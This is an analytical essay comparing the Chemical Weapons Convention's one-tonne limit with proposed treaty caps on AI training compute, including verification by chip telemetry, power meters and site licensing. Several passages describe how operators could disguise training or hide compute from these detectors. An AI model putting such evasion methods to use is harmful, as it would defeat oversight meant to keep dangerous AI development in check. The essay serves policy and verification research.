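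Both proposals mainly restrict single training runs and the hardware behind them, and neither caps a country's total training compute the way the Convention caps its total Schedule 1 chemicals. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that a future agreement might also target runs and hardware, by restricting the FLOP of a training run and the size, number and location of data centres.

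The production quotas come closest to a national limit, but they restrict the country that makes the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. A quota for Taiwan would limit the world's supply without determining how much American or Chinese companies could buy.

Licences could in principle create a national cap. If an authority issued a country's chip owners licences totalling 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, their chips could not lawfully perform more operations than that. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not suggest this use of licences. A simple licence would apply to every operation, including those used to answer customers' questions, so it would cap inference as well as training.

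### What a per-run limit leaves open

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would still allow a country to do a great deal of training. The 200,000 H100s in the estimate for Mythos, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and three-quarters:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 6,250 seconds

In a year, the same chips could complete about 5,000 such runs, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. American or Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve that many, but the draft sets no limit on the total.

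This matters less for AI models than for chemicals, because quantities of a chemical add up. An army could use a thousand one-kilogram batches of sarin together as a tonne, but a thousand models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each do not combine into one model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the main danger is a single extremely capable model, a per-run limit addresses it directly, and a national cap alone does not.

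Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads. Their proposal similarly limits the size of each training run.

A country's total would still matter in at least three situations.

#### Repeated training of one model

A developer could train a model with slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP and then give it ten further rounds of training at just under 10²³ each, for a total of almost twice the limit for a single run. The draft restricts the size of each round but does not state whether successive rounds count together. Inspectors would have to approve each round, so they could stop the practice if they noticed it, but a rule that added up the rounds would be clearer.

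A similar problem affects limits on individual chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the cap. One remedy in their paper is a digital receipt that records how much computation has gone into a model so far. Each chip would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on with the partly trained model, so the final receipt would show the model's total however many runs the developer had used. A cap on each model's total would then prevent this kind of evasion without a national cap.

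#### Experiments

Companies use many small runs to discover better training methods. A developer could learn from five thousand lawful experiments how to get much more from its next run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A national cap would limit how many of these experiments a country's developers could run. Scher and colleagues propose something more direct and much more intrusive. They would ban research that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and restrict runs in the monitored band to approved methods.

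#### Breaking the agreement openly

Because the Convention limits holdings, a compliant state that decides to leave or break the treaty starts with at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. Training compute cannot be stored, but chips can, so the closest equivalent would be a cap on the number of chips in each country.

The draft has no such ceiling. A country could lawfully keep hundreds of thousands of chips running existing models in monitored data centres. If it expelled the inspectors, it could use 200,000 H100s to complete a training run the size of the Mythos estimate in about three months. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer to keep the chips because people can use them for safe and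 valuable work.

The draft tries to reduce the risk in other ways. A country must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, compared with 90 days under the Convention, and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during those 12 months. The Executive Council may also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, to allow replacements and modest growth while preventing countries from building up a large reserve.

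A yearly production limit would eventually restrict the number of chips in use, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If the limit were a million chips a year and each lasted four years, the stock would level off at about four million. But one country could hold all of these chips, since the draft's optional limit does not divide them among states.

### The Schedule 1 rule and the draft, part by part

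Most parts of the Schedule 1 rule have a rough counterpart in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The tonne is the main exception.

| Schedule 1 rule | Nearest counterpart in the draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| At most one tonne held at any time | None | Declared sites may hold any number of chips |
| At most one tonne acquired in a year | Optional limit on yearly chip production | No figure and no national shares |
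| One single small-scale facility | Declared data centres | No fixed number of sites |
| Limits on reaction vessels | Optional limits on chip speed and connections | No figures |
| Smaller declared sites making up to 10 kg a year | Monitored runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit per run, with no yearly total |
| No declaration for laboratories making less than 100 g a year | No report for runs up to 10²² FLOP | Limit per run, with no yearly total |
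| Four permitted purposes | Exceptions for activities that officials judge safe | Exceptions can go above the main limit |
| Transfers only to other members | Chip sales to non-members normally refused | Applies to equipment |

#### The single facility

A state needs only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, so one main site is enough. Data centres, by contrast, serve companies and the public across a country, and the draft lets the largest ones stay in place under private ownership. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. The draft bars governments from having so many sites that monitoring becomes impractical, and it lets the Technical Body tell them to merge some. It sets no maximum number.

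#### Reaction vessels

The 16-chip limit resembles the limits on reaction vessels because both restrict the size of equipment. But the vessel limits apply inside the approved site, where they keep production slow, while the chip limit applies only outside declared sites and so does nothing to slow a declared data centre.

A closer match is the Technical Body's power to restrict how fast chips in a declared data centre work or exchange data. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. With slow enough cables, a data centre could answer users' questions but would struggle to train a large model. An inspector could check the cables much as an OPCW inspector checks the volume of a vessel.

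Developers may be able to get around limits on the connections between groups of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips worked about as well with a hundredth of the usual connection speed. They conclude that limits on connections may soon lose much of their effect. The Convention's vessel limits have no comparable weakness, because a 100-litre vessel can't hold more than 100 litres.

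#### The exemption for small laboratories

More than 10,000 exempt laboratories would have to work at their limit to make a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year. The draft's exemption would be about as safe if a country had a national cap of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, as a series of exempt runs lasting a week each:

5 × 10²⁷ ÷ 5 × 10²³ = 10,000 clusters

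Those clusters would cost about $5 billion, and their owners would have to buy 160,000 chips without attracting attention. But if a government set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for only a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, 200 undeclared clusters costing about $100 million could match it. A strict national cap would therefore need a smaller exemption or a good way to find small clusters.

### How these authors use the Convention

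Scher and colleagues cite the Convention's declarations and inspections of chemical weapons factories as a precedent for declaring data centres, and the 1998 American law that implemented the Convention as a precedent for applying a treaty to private companies. They also adapt the Convention's procedure for questioning another member, which 45 states used against Russia in 2021, and cut the time for an answer from ten days to five because AI develops so quickly.

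But they do not use the one-tonne limit as a precedent for their numbers. Besides the nuclear test treaty, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Although START capped each country's total, the draft agreements limit each training run instead.

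Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their plan with the Convention at greater length, also without mentioning the one-tonne limit. They focus more on its controls on precursors. They liken computing power to an ingredient for dangerous AI, which governments may find easier to control than the finished product. The comparison is reasonable, but it fits Schedules 2 and 3 better, which cover many of the ingredients that industry uses and set no national ceiling.

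They also argue that the Convention's layers of inspection make it hard for a state to hide a chemical weapons programme. Syria's record is strong evidence against this.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study the OPCW alongside nuclear, biological and export-control agreements. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers, technical experts who can keep up with change, and benefits that persuade countries to join, such as the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry. They do not discuss the one-tonne limit either. They argue that the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections is crucial to its effectiveness. This is hard to accept, because no member had requested such an inspection by October 2025.

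The draft by Scher and colleagues could make challenge inspections even harder to obtain. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft, every council member must approve an inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. Their draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

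On enforcement, Wasil and colleagues point to the UN Security Council's deadlock over Syria. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would avoid such a deadlock by letting any member act against a country if it had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions and diplomacy would normally come first, but the draft also permits cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centres as a last resort. The Executive Council would review an attack and could punish a member that had misused this power, but only if the United States and China agreed.

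None of these authors explains why the comparison leaves out the one-tonne limit. One likely reason is that the limit restricts work that remains lawful under a ban based on purpose, whereas the AI proposals use compute to define what is banned.

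## Can a country's training compute be counted?

Under the one-tonne limit, a kilogram of sarin adds a kilogram to a state's total whether its owner plans to use it to test gas masks or to fill a shell. A training cap would apply to only one use of AI chips, which also run finished models for customers, so an inspector who had found every chip in a country still would not know how much training they had done. The inspector would also have to detect the training as it happened, because the owner of a trained model can copy it without using more training compute.

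### The calculation for a million chips

The amount of computing a country does in a year is:

annual compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds in a year

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose a country has one million chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit format. If utilisation is 40 per cent, the total for the year is:

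10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A national cap of 10²⁷ FLOP a year would let the country use about 8 per cent of its compute for training. To confirm compliance, inspectors would have to show that the other 92 per cent was not used for training.

Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites and look up their maximum speed, but utilisation is harder to establish. If they knew only that utilisation was between 35 and 45 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a range about three times as wide as the cap.

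Errors in sorting training from other work are also large compared with the cap.

| Share of the year's compute put in the wrong category | Amount | Compared with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13% |
| 3% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 38% |
| 5% | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 63% |
| 8% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 101% |

By comparison, the ordinary measuring error in the earlier material balance for nerve agent was about 3 kg, or 0.3 per cent of the one-tonne limit. Training is hard to check because the cap is a small part of the country's total computing. If the cap were 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about half of that total, an error of 3 per cent of the total would be only 6 per cent of the cap.

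### Where training shades into inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to sort compute into training and inference because it combines the two. The model has to generate attempts before the developer can adjust it.

How much of this is inference depends on the unit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the operations for each token, a word or part of a word, that the model generates. For a model with N parameters, generating the token takes about 2N operations. Running it through a reference model for comparison takes another 2N, and adjusting the parameters takes 6N:

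2N + 2N + 6N = 10N

By this estimate, the adjustment accounts for 60 per cent of the operations and generation for 20 per cent, but generation takes a much larger share of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured it at 49 per cent of the average training step, and at 58 per cent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took more than 95 per cent of the time once responses could reach 32,000 tokens or more. During generation, the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour.

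A detector that labels periods of time could therefore measure a very different amount of training from the FLOP count used for a cap. Suppose 1,000 chips do reinforcement learning for 100 hours and spend 95 per cent of that time generating attempts. If the detector labels each chip-hour by what the chip is doing, it would record 95,000 chip-hours of inference and 5,000 of training, although the whole job was training.

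Reinforcement learning is now a substantial part of model development. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million GPU-hours in one full development pipeline, or 17 per cent of the compute. That share excludes the compute used beforehand to generate training data.

Developers can also change how they divide compute within reinforcement learning (RL). *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the work into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model, and each part's share of the compute varies with the design. If a cap counted only the updates, developers would have a reason to use more compute for generation and scoring.

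#### Training data written by models

Models also write training data for other models. Suppose a model with 10¹² parameters writes 10¹³ tokens, and a developer uses them to train a smaller model with 10¹¹ parameters. By the same rules of thumb, the two steps take:

- Writing the data: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Training the smaller model: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

More than three-quarters of the compute goes into generating the smaller model's training data. This is inference, so a cap that counted only the smaller model's training would miss it.

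Data generation is hard to count because its output may not be used for training until later. A company could answer a customer's question in March and add the answer to a training set in October. An inspector watching the chips in March could not have known this would happen. Developers usually discard the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but even these may be worth keeping. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its parameters.

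### Three ways to draw the line

A cap could count only pretraining, count all training, or limit the country's total computing capacity.

| What the cap covers | What inspectors must establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | The size of each large initial run | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and data written by models |
| All training | The purpose of nearly all work on AI chips | Work that becomes training data only later, unless inspectors reclassify it |
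| Total computing capacity | The number and speed of the chips | Nothing, but it restricts inference too |

Pretraining is the easiest kind of training to recognise, since it usually keeps many chips working together for weeks. But developers could avoid a cap that covered only pretraining by moving work into post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes a pipeline in which such a cap would already have missed at least 17 per cent of the compute.

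Counting all training compute fits the cap's purpose best. The count would have to include the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning and to write training data for other models. Inspectors would then need to trace how a model's outputs were used as well as what the chips were doing, much like tracking a chemical after it leaves the plant.

A cap on capacity avoids these questions. If a country's chips could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP a year even at full speed, it would not matter what they were doing. The largest number of chips that meets this condition is:

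10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 32,000 chips

The country in the example would have to give up about 97 per cent of its million chips. A cap set at its existing capacity would let it keep them all, but would also allow it to do 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training. A capacity cap is the easiest kind to verify, but it either shuts down most inference or leaves training almost unrestricted.

### Proposed verification methods

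*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI, which it defines as the use of thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to provide evidence of compliance independently of the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
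| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware around them |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors rerun some declared work and check the total against measurements such as power use | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
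| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Precedents exist; effectiveness unclear |

The methods that are ready now could expose a secret training run, but they are poorly suited to measuring its compute. An engineer might know that a company trained a model without permission but not know whether the country's total was 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The technical layers could in principle measure that total, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until research and infrastructure progress substantially.

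The sensor layer most resembles the material balance used for chemicals, because it tests whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the country being checked. Five need little or no access to that country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the country's permission. Tracking the location of chips and making chips report unauthorised use depend on agreed hardware rules, and probably on further research.

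Most of the first five methods are better at finding data centres than at counting training compute. Energy monitoring is an exception, because an inspector can convert a site's electricity use into an approximate number of operations. Wasil and colleagues expect such estimates to reveal only large violations. They also think data centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

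### Experiments in telling training from inference

In 2026 researchers began to test parts of these schemes. The broadest experiment, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used data from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The researchers took nine readings a second from each chip's built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, and trained software to recognise training without seeing the model or its data. The software was right 98.2 per cent of the time, mistook other work for training in 3.06 per cent of cases and missed 1.1 per cent of the training.

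Those are good results for detecting training, but they would not be good enough to enforce the cap in the example. Suppose the country trains exactly 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same error rates apply to all its computing. The software would miss about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, only 1 per cent of the cap. But it would also label 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of other work as training, so a compliant country would appear to be about a third over its limit. Inspectors could subtract an allowance for false positives, but a country with fewer false positives than expected could use the difference for illegal training.

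Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised training in ways the software had not encountered, but it recovered once they added examples of those disguises. The method assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that such measurements should ideally come from a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware.

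#### Sensors outside the chip

An external sensor avoids the need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters.

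They made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and the best version of the detector still caught nearly all of the disguised runs. The training in both sets was ordinary fine-tuning. Neither set included reinforcement learning, in which long periods of generation separate the updates, and a detector that relies on updates could label most of those periods as inference.

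In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built a detector that needs no examples of training. He recorded the current of one H200 during declared work, which was idling, reading prompts and generating answers, and the detector flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a day of tests, it also caught all 188 training episodes hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

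This is closer to how the OPCW inspects a chemical site, because the inspector starts from a declaration and looks for departures from it. An alarm shows that the work was undeclared but doesn't show whether it was training. The recordings of declared work must also contain nothing else. When Kimpson added training to them, the detector could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or look for simultaneous alarms on many chips. Kimpson's test also used only one small model on one chip and included no reinforcement learning.

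#### Signals from a whole data centre

When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly compute and then exchange results, often about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the rhythm even when its speed drifts. It needs only one power meter for the whole site, read at least twice a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

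The power traces were computer-generated, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. It works only for training in which the chips keep in step, and it cannot measure the size of a run. Batteries could smooth out the rhythm in power use, although inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Network traffic can also help distinguish training from serving customers. During training, groups of chips that process different data need to share the resulting corrections to the model, whereas chips that answer separate customers do not. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for this traffic but warn that new methods of distributed training could make the approach ineffective.

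### Measuring how much training took place

A cap also requires a quantity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well a power meter can provide one. The basic relationship is:

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. On one Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. The same energy total could therefore come from very different amounts of arithmetic. An operator can do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspector assume that it used high-energy ones, and use the spare energy for hidden work.

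Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work a chip could do without a meter ruling it out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed. The table applies their shares to the million-chip country, whose chips could together perform about 3.15 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at full speed. The results are only a rough guide because they are scaled up from one chip.

| Case | Share of full-speed capacity | Equivalent for a million chips | Multiple of the cap |
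|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the inspector | 116% | 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 37 |
| Hidden work that one constructed schedule could achieve | At least 41% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 |
| Best case, with the strictest controls | 5.9% | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.9 |

The worst case exceeds 100 per cent because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. In the best case, inspectors can rerun the declared work and observe how the chips are operating, but they still could not rule out hidden work nearly twice the size of the cap.

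Inspectors can therefore check the number of chips fairly well and may soon be able to detect many kinds of training. They can't yet measure a country's training accurately enough to enforce a cap of 8 per cent of its computing. The rules on chemical production sites may offer a way round this problem, because they restrict where chemicals are produced and what equipment is used.

### One licensed training site per country

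Suppose a treaty allowed each country to train large models at only one licensed site. Inspectors at every other data centre would then just have to check whether any training was taking place, which is much easier than measuring how much.

Inspectors could detect training more reliably by monitoring a site for longer. A 30-day training run contains 8,640 five-minute windows. A detector that caught only half of them and had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 4,300 alarms during the run, compared with about 86 over the same period at a site where no training took place. Inspectors could easily tell the two sites apart.

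Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues show the same advantage and its limits. The best disguise they found hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. Watching for longer, however long, would have caught almost none of the rest. In small-scale tests, this disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train the model.

At the licensed site, inspectors could enforce the cap by counting chips. A site with 32,000 of the chips in the example could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year even at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would do only 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its developers could use less than half of the allowance. If the treaty allowed 79,000 chips, they could reach the cap at 40 per cent utilisation but exceed it by up to 150 per cent at higher utilisation. Either chip limit would have to be halved if the chips could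 work twice as fast in 8-bit format.

In the Convention, the limit on equipment only supports the limit on weight, but at a licensed training site, a limit on equipment could be the main way to cap compute.

The weak point is work that other sites do for the licensed one. If a developer has only 32,000 chips for training, it has a strong reason to use the other 968,000 to generate training data and attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model changes with every update, so the outside chips would need to keep receiving new versions and sending back new attempts. Inspectors could look for that traffic. A one-off dataset is much harder to catch, because 10¹³ tokens at about four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

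The treaty would therefore have to restrict the data the licensed site could bring in, or accept that the cap did not cover data produced elsewhere. It would also need an exemption for small runs, since companies and universities train small models on ordinary equipment.

### A limit on cluster size

Suppose a treaty adapted the Convention's limits on reaction vessels by allowing at most 10,000 chips in each cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, one cluster would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP:

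10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

The country's total would not change, because its million chips could form 100 clusters that together could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Eight of those clusters could use up the whole national cap. The Convention avoids this weakness by also limiting the combined volume of the vessels at a state's main site.

A cluster limit would not slow down large individual runs if developers could combine clusters. Distributed training methods make this easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cited research on a method that needed only a hundredth of the usual connection speed. If such a method worked across 50 permitted clusters without losing efficiency, the clusters' 500,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

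#### Runs spread over many small sites

A national cap would still cover a training run split between sites, but each site's operator would see only a small part of it. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work arguing that authorities could detect this, provided each company could tell what its own chips were doing. Their detector performed well on training that used up to eight chips in one machine, but that is a much easier case than training spread over many sites.

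A power meter might still detect the part of the run at each site, because the chips there would normally operate in sync. Inspectors would then have to work out which sites belonged to the same run. They could compare start times and look for regular data transfers between sites, but that evidence would be weaker if the sites needed to communicate less often.

Small undeclared sites are a harder problem, as Syria's undeclared chemical sites were for the OPCW. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task, because sensors at known sites cannot detect them. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so 80 such sites could match the national cap. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether authorities could find a data centre of that size.

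Tracking chips from the factory may be more practical than searching for buildings. The 80 sites would need 80,000 chips, or 8 per cent of the country's one million chips. If the authorities lost track of that many, the country could secretly do twice as much training as it is permitted.

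## Keeping a fixed limit up to date

Developers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A fixed cap would therefore permit increasingly capable models, even if training compute were counted perfectly. A tonne of sarin, by contrast, is as dangerous today as it was when the Convention opened for signature in 1993.

The one-tonne limit has never changed, and the rules around it have changed only rarely. The OPCW's published treaty text includes three changes to the annexes, from 1999, 2005 and 2020. The 1999 change sped up small medical shipments of saxitoxin. The 2005 change concerned former chemical weapons factories and is unrelated to the limit. The 2020 change added Novichok-type nerve agents to Schedule 1.

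### Two procedures for changing the treaty

Article XV sets out a full amendment procedure and a simplified one. A full amendment can change any part of the treaty, but it is very hard to pass. At least a third of the members, now 65 of 193, must agree within 30 days to consider the proposal. At a special conference, a majority of all members must then vote for it and none may vote against. Every member that voted for it must then ratify it. A single member can defeat an amendment by voting no, or delay it indefinitely by voting yes and failing to ratify.

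The simplified procedure applies only to the annexes and has no veto:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
3. Members then have 90 days to object. If the Council has recommended adoption and nobody objects, the change passes without a vote.
4. If a member does object, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
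5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

An uncontested change therefore takes about a year if everyone uses the full time allowed.

#### Which procedure applies to the tonne

The one-tonne limit is in Part VI of the Verification Annex, so members could probably change it by the simplified procedure. Article XV excludes a few passages of the annexes from that procedure, such as the rules on challenge inspections, but not Part VI. Members have already used the procedure once to change Part VI, in the saxitoxin case.

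The remaining condition is that a change must concern "only" matters "of an administrative or technical nature", terms the treaty does not define. A government that wanted to lower the limit to 500 kg could argue that it was adjusting a technical threshold, while an opponent could reply that the figure determines how much nerve agent a state may lawfully possess, which is central to the treaty. The Council would consider this question first, and the Conference would settle it if any member objected to the Council's recommendation. Members would need a full amendment only if they decided that the figure was neither administrative nor technical.

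A new figure in Part VI would also leave the one-tonne exemption for small plants in Article II unchanged. The simplified procedure does not cover the articles, so members would need a full amendment to make the exemption match the new figure.

### Faster shipments of saxitoxin

Saxitoxin builds up in shellfish when they feed on certain algae. People who eat the shellfish can die of paralysis, so by 1998 more than 30 countries tested for the toxin. Their laboratories needed small amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the tests. But saxitoxin is a Schedule 1 chemical, so international shipments required 30 days' notice.

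Scientists at a meeting in The Hague in September 1998 said that suppliers, who had previously delivered saxitoxin within days, could now take six to eight weeks (OPCW, *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin*, 1998). Nobody could predict when poisonous algae would appear or how long shellfish would stay contaminated, so a laboratory might run out of saxitoxin just when it most needed to test. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk. They proposed that amounts below 5 mg would be enough for urgent research and health needs.

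The Council first approved a temporary guideline, then recommended a permanent change to Part VI. No member had objected by the 15 April 1999 deadline, according to CBWCB (1999), a bulletin on the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The change took effect on 31 October, 13 months after the scientists' meeting.

Shipments of 5 mg or less for medical or diagnostic purposes no longer need 30 days' notice. Governments must still notify the OPCW by the time of the shipment and include it in their yearly declarations, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The change did not help researchers whose work was neither medical nor diagnostic.

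Governments also had to update their own laws. Finland was the first to report doing so, with a law timed to take effect on the same day as the treaty change, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). American importers must still give their government three days' notice of these small shipments, compared with 45 days for other Schedule 1 imports, under *15 C.F.R. Part 712*.

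The OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) reports that adults have died after swallowing as little as 0.5 mg of saxitoxin, a tenth of the amount in a 5 mg shipment. But it would take 200 million such shipments to make a tonne, so members could relax the notice rule without weakening the national limit.

### Adding Novichok-type agents to Schedule 1

The nerve agent used in Salisbury was not on Schedule 1, so a state that made such agents for defensive research did not have to declare them or count them towards its one-tonne limit.

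The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia responded with proposals of its own. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) records how the two sets of proposals went through the simplified procedure.

| Step | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
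|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended adoption on 14 January 2019 | Examined the proposals on 25 February 2019 |
| Objection within 90 days | One member | One member |
| Revised proposal | None | 24 September 2019 |
| Conference decision | Adopted on 27 November 2019 | Adopted on 27 November 2019 |
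| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Because of the objections, both sets of proposals went to the Conference. In the meantime, Russia held talks with the three Western governments and revised its text. Schedule 1 gained four entries: the two families, a single related chemical, and a group of carbamates, which belong to a different chemical class.

The new rules took effect almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack. This was quick for a treaty with 193 members, especially as Britain was accusing Russia of the attack. Under the full amendment procedure, either side could have blocked the other's proposal with a single vote.

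#### The effect on declarations

The treaty has no special rules for declaring chemicals that members add to the lists, so the Technical Secretariat had to work out how the existing rules applied. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states these dates:

- From 7 June 2020, they had to notify the OPCW of international transfers of the new chemicals.
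- By 2 October 2020, they had to declare any site already making the chemicals that would continue in 2021, and forecast its production for that year.
- By 31 March 2021, they had to report what declared sites had done with the chemicals between 7 June and the end of 2020.

So the OPCW had no complete set of reports on this work until three years after Salisbury. The Secretariat also let sites already working with the chemicals continue without stopping for the usual 180-day notice period.

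The new Schedule 1 entries covered many individual chemicals. The 2024 edition of an OPCW guide to declared chemicals includes 84 of them, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

The one-tonne limit became stricter on 7 June 2020, when some Novichoks were added to Schedule 1, although the number stayed the same. A state that held 950 kg of older Schedule 1 chemicals and 100 kg of these Novichoks for defensive research would have been within the limit the day before and 50 kg over it once the change took effect. But a list can only include chemicals that its drafters know about or anticipate, and ten weeks after the new entries came into force, Navalny was poisoned with an unlisted agent.

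### Algorithmic efficiency

The one-tonne limit applies to a finished product, while a compute cap applies to an ingredient. If chemists found a way to make twice as much sarin from the same ingredients, a state could still hold only one tonne. But if developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, a country can train more models, or more capable ones, under the same cap.

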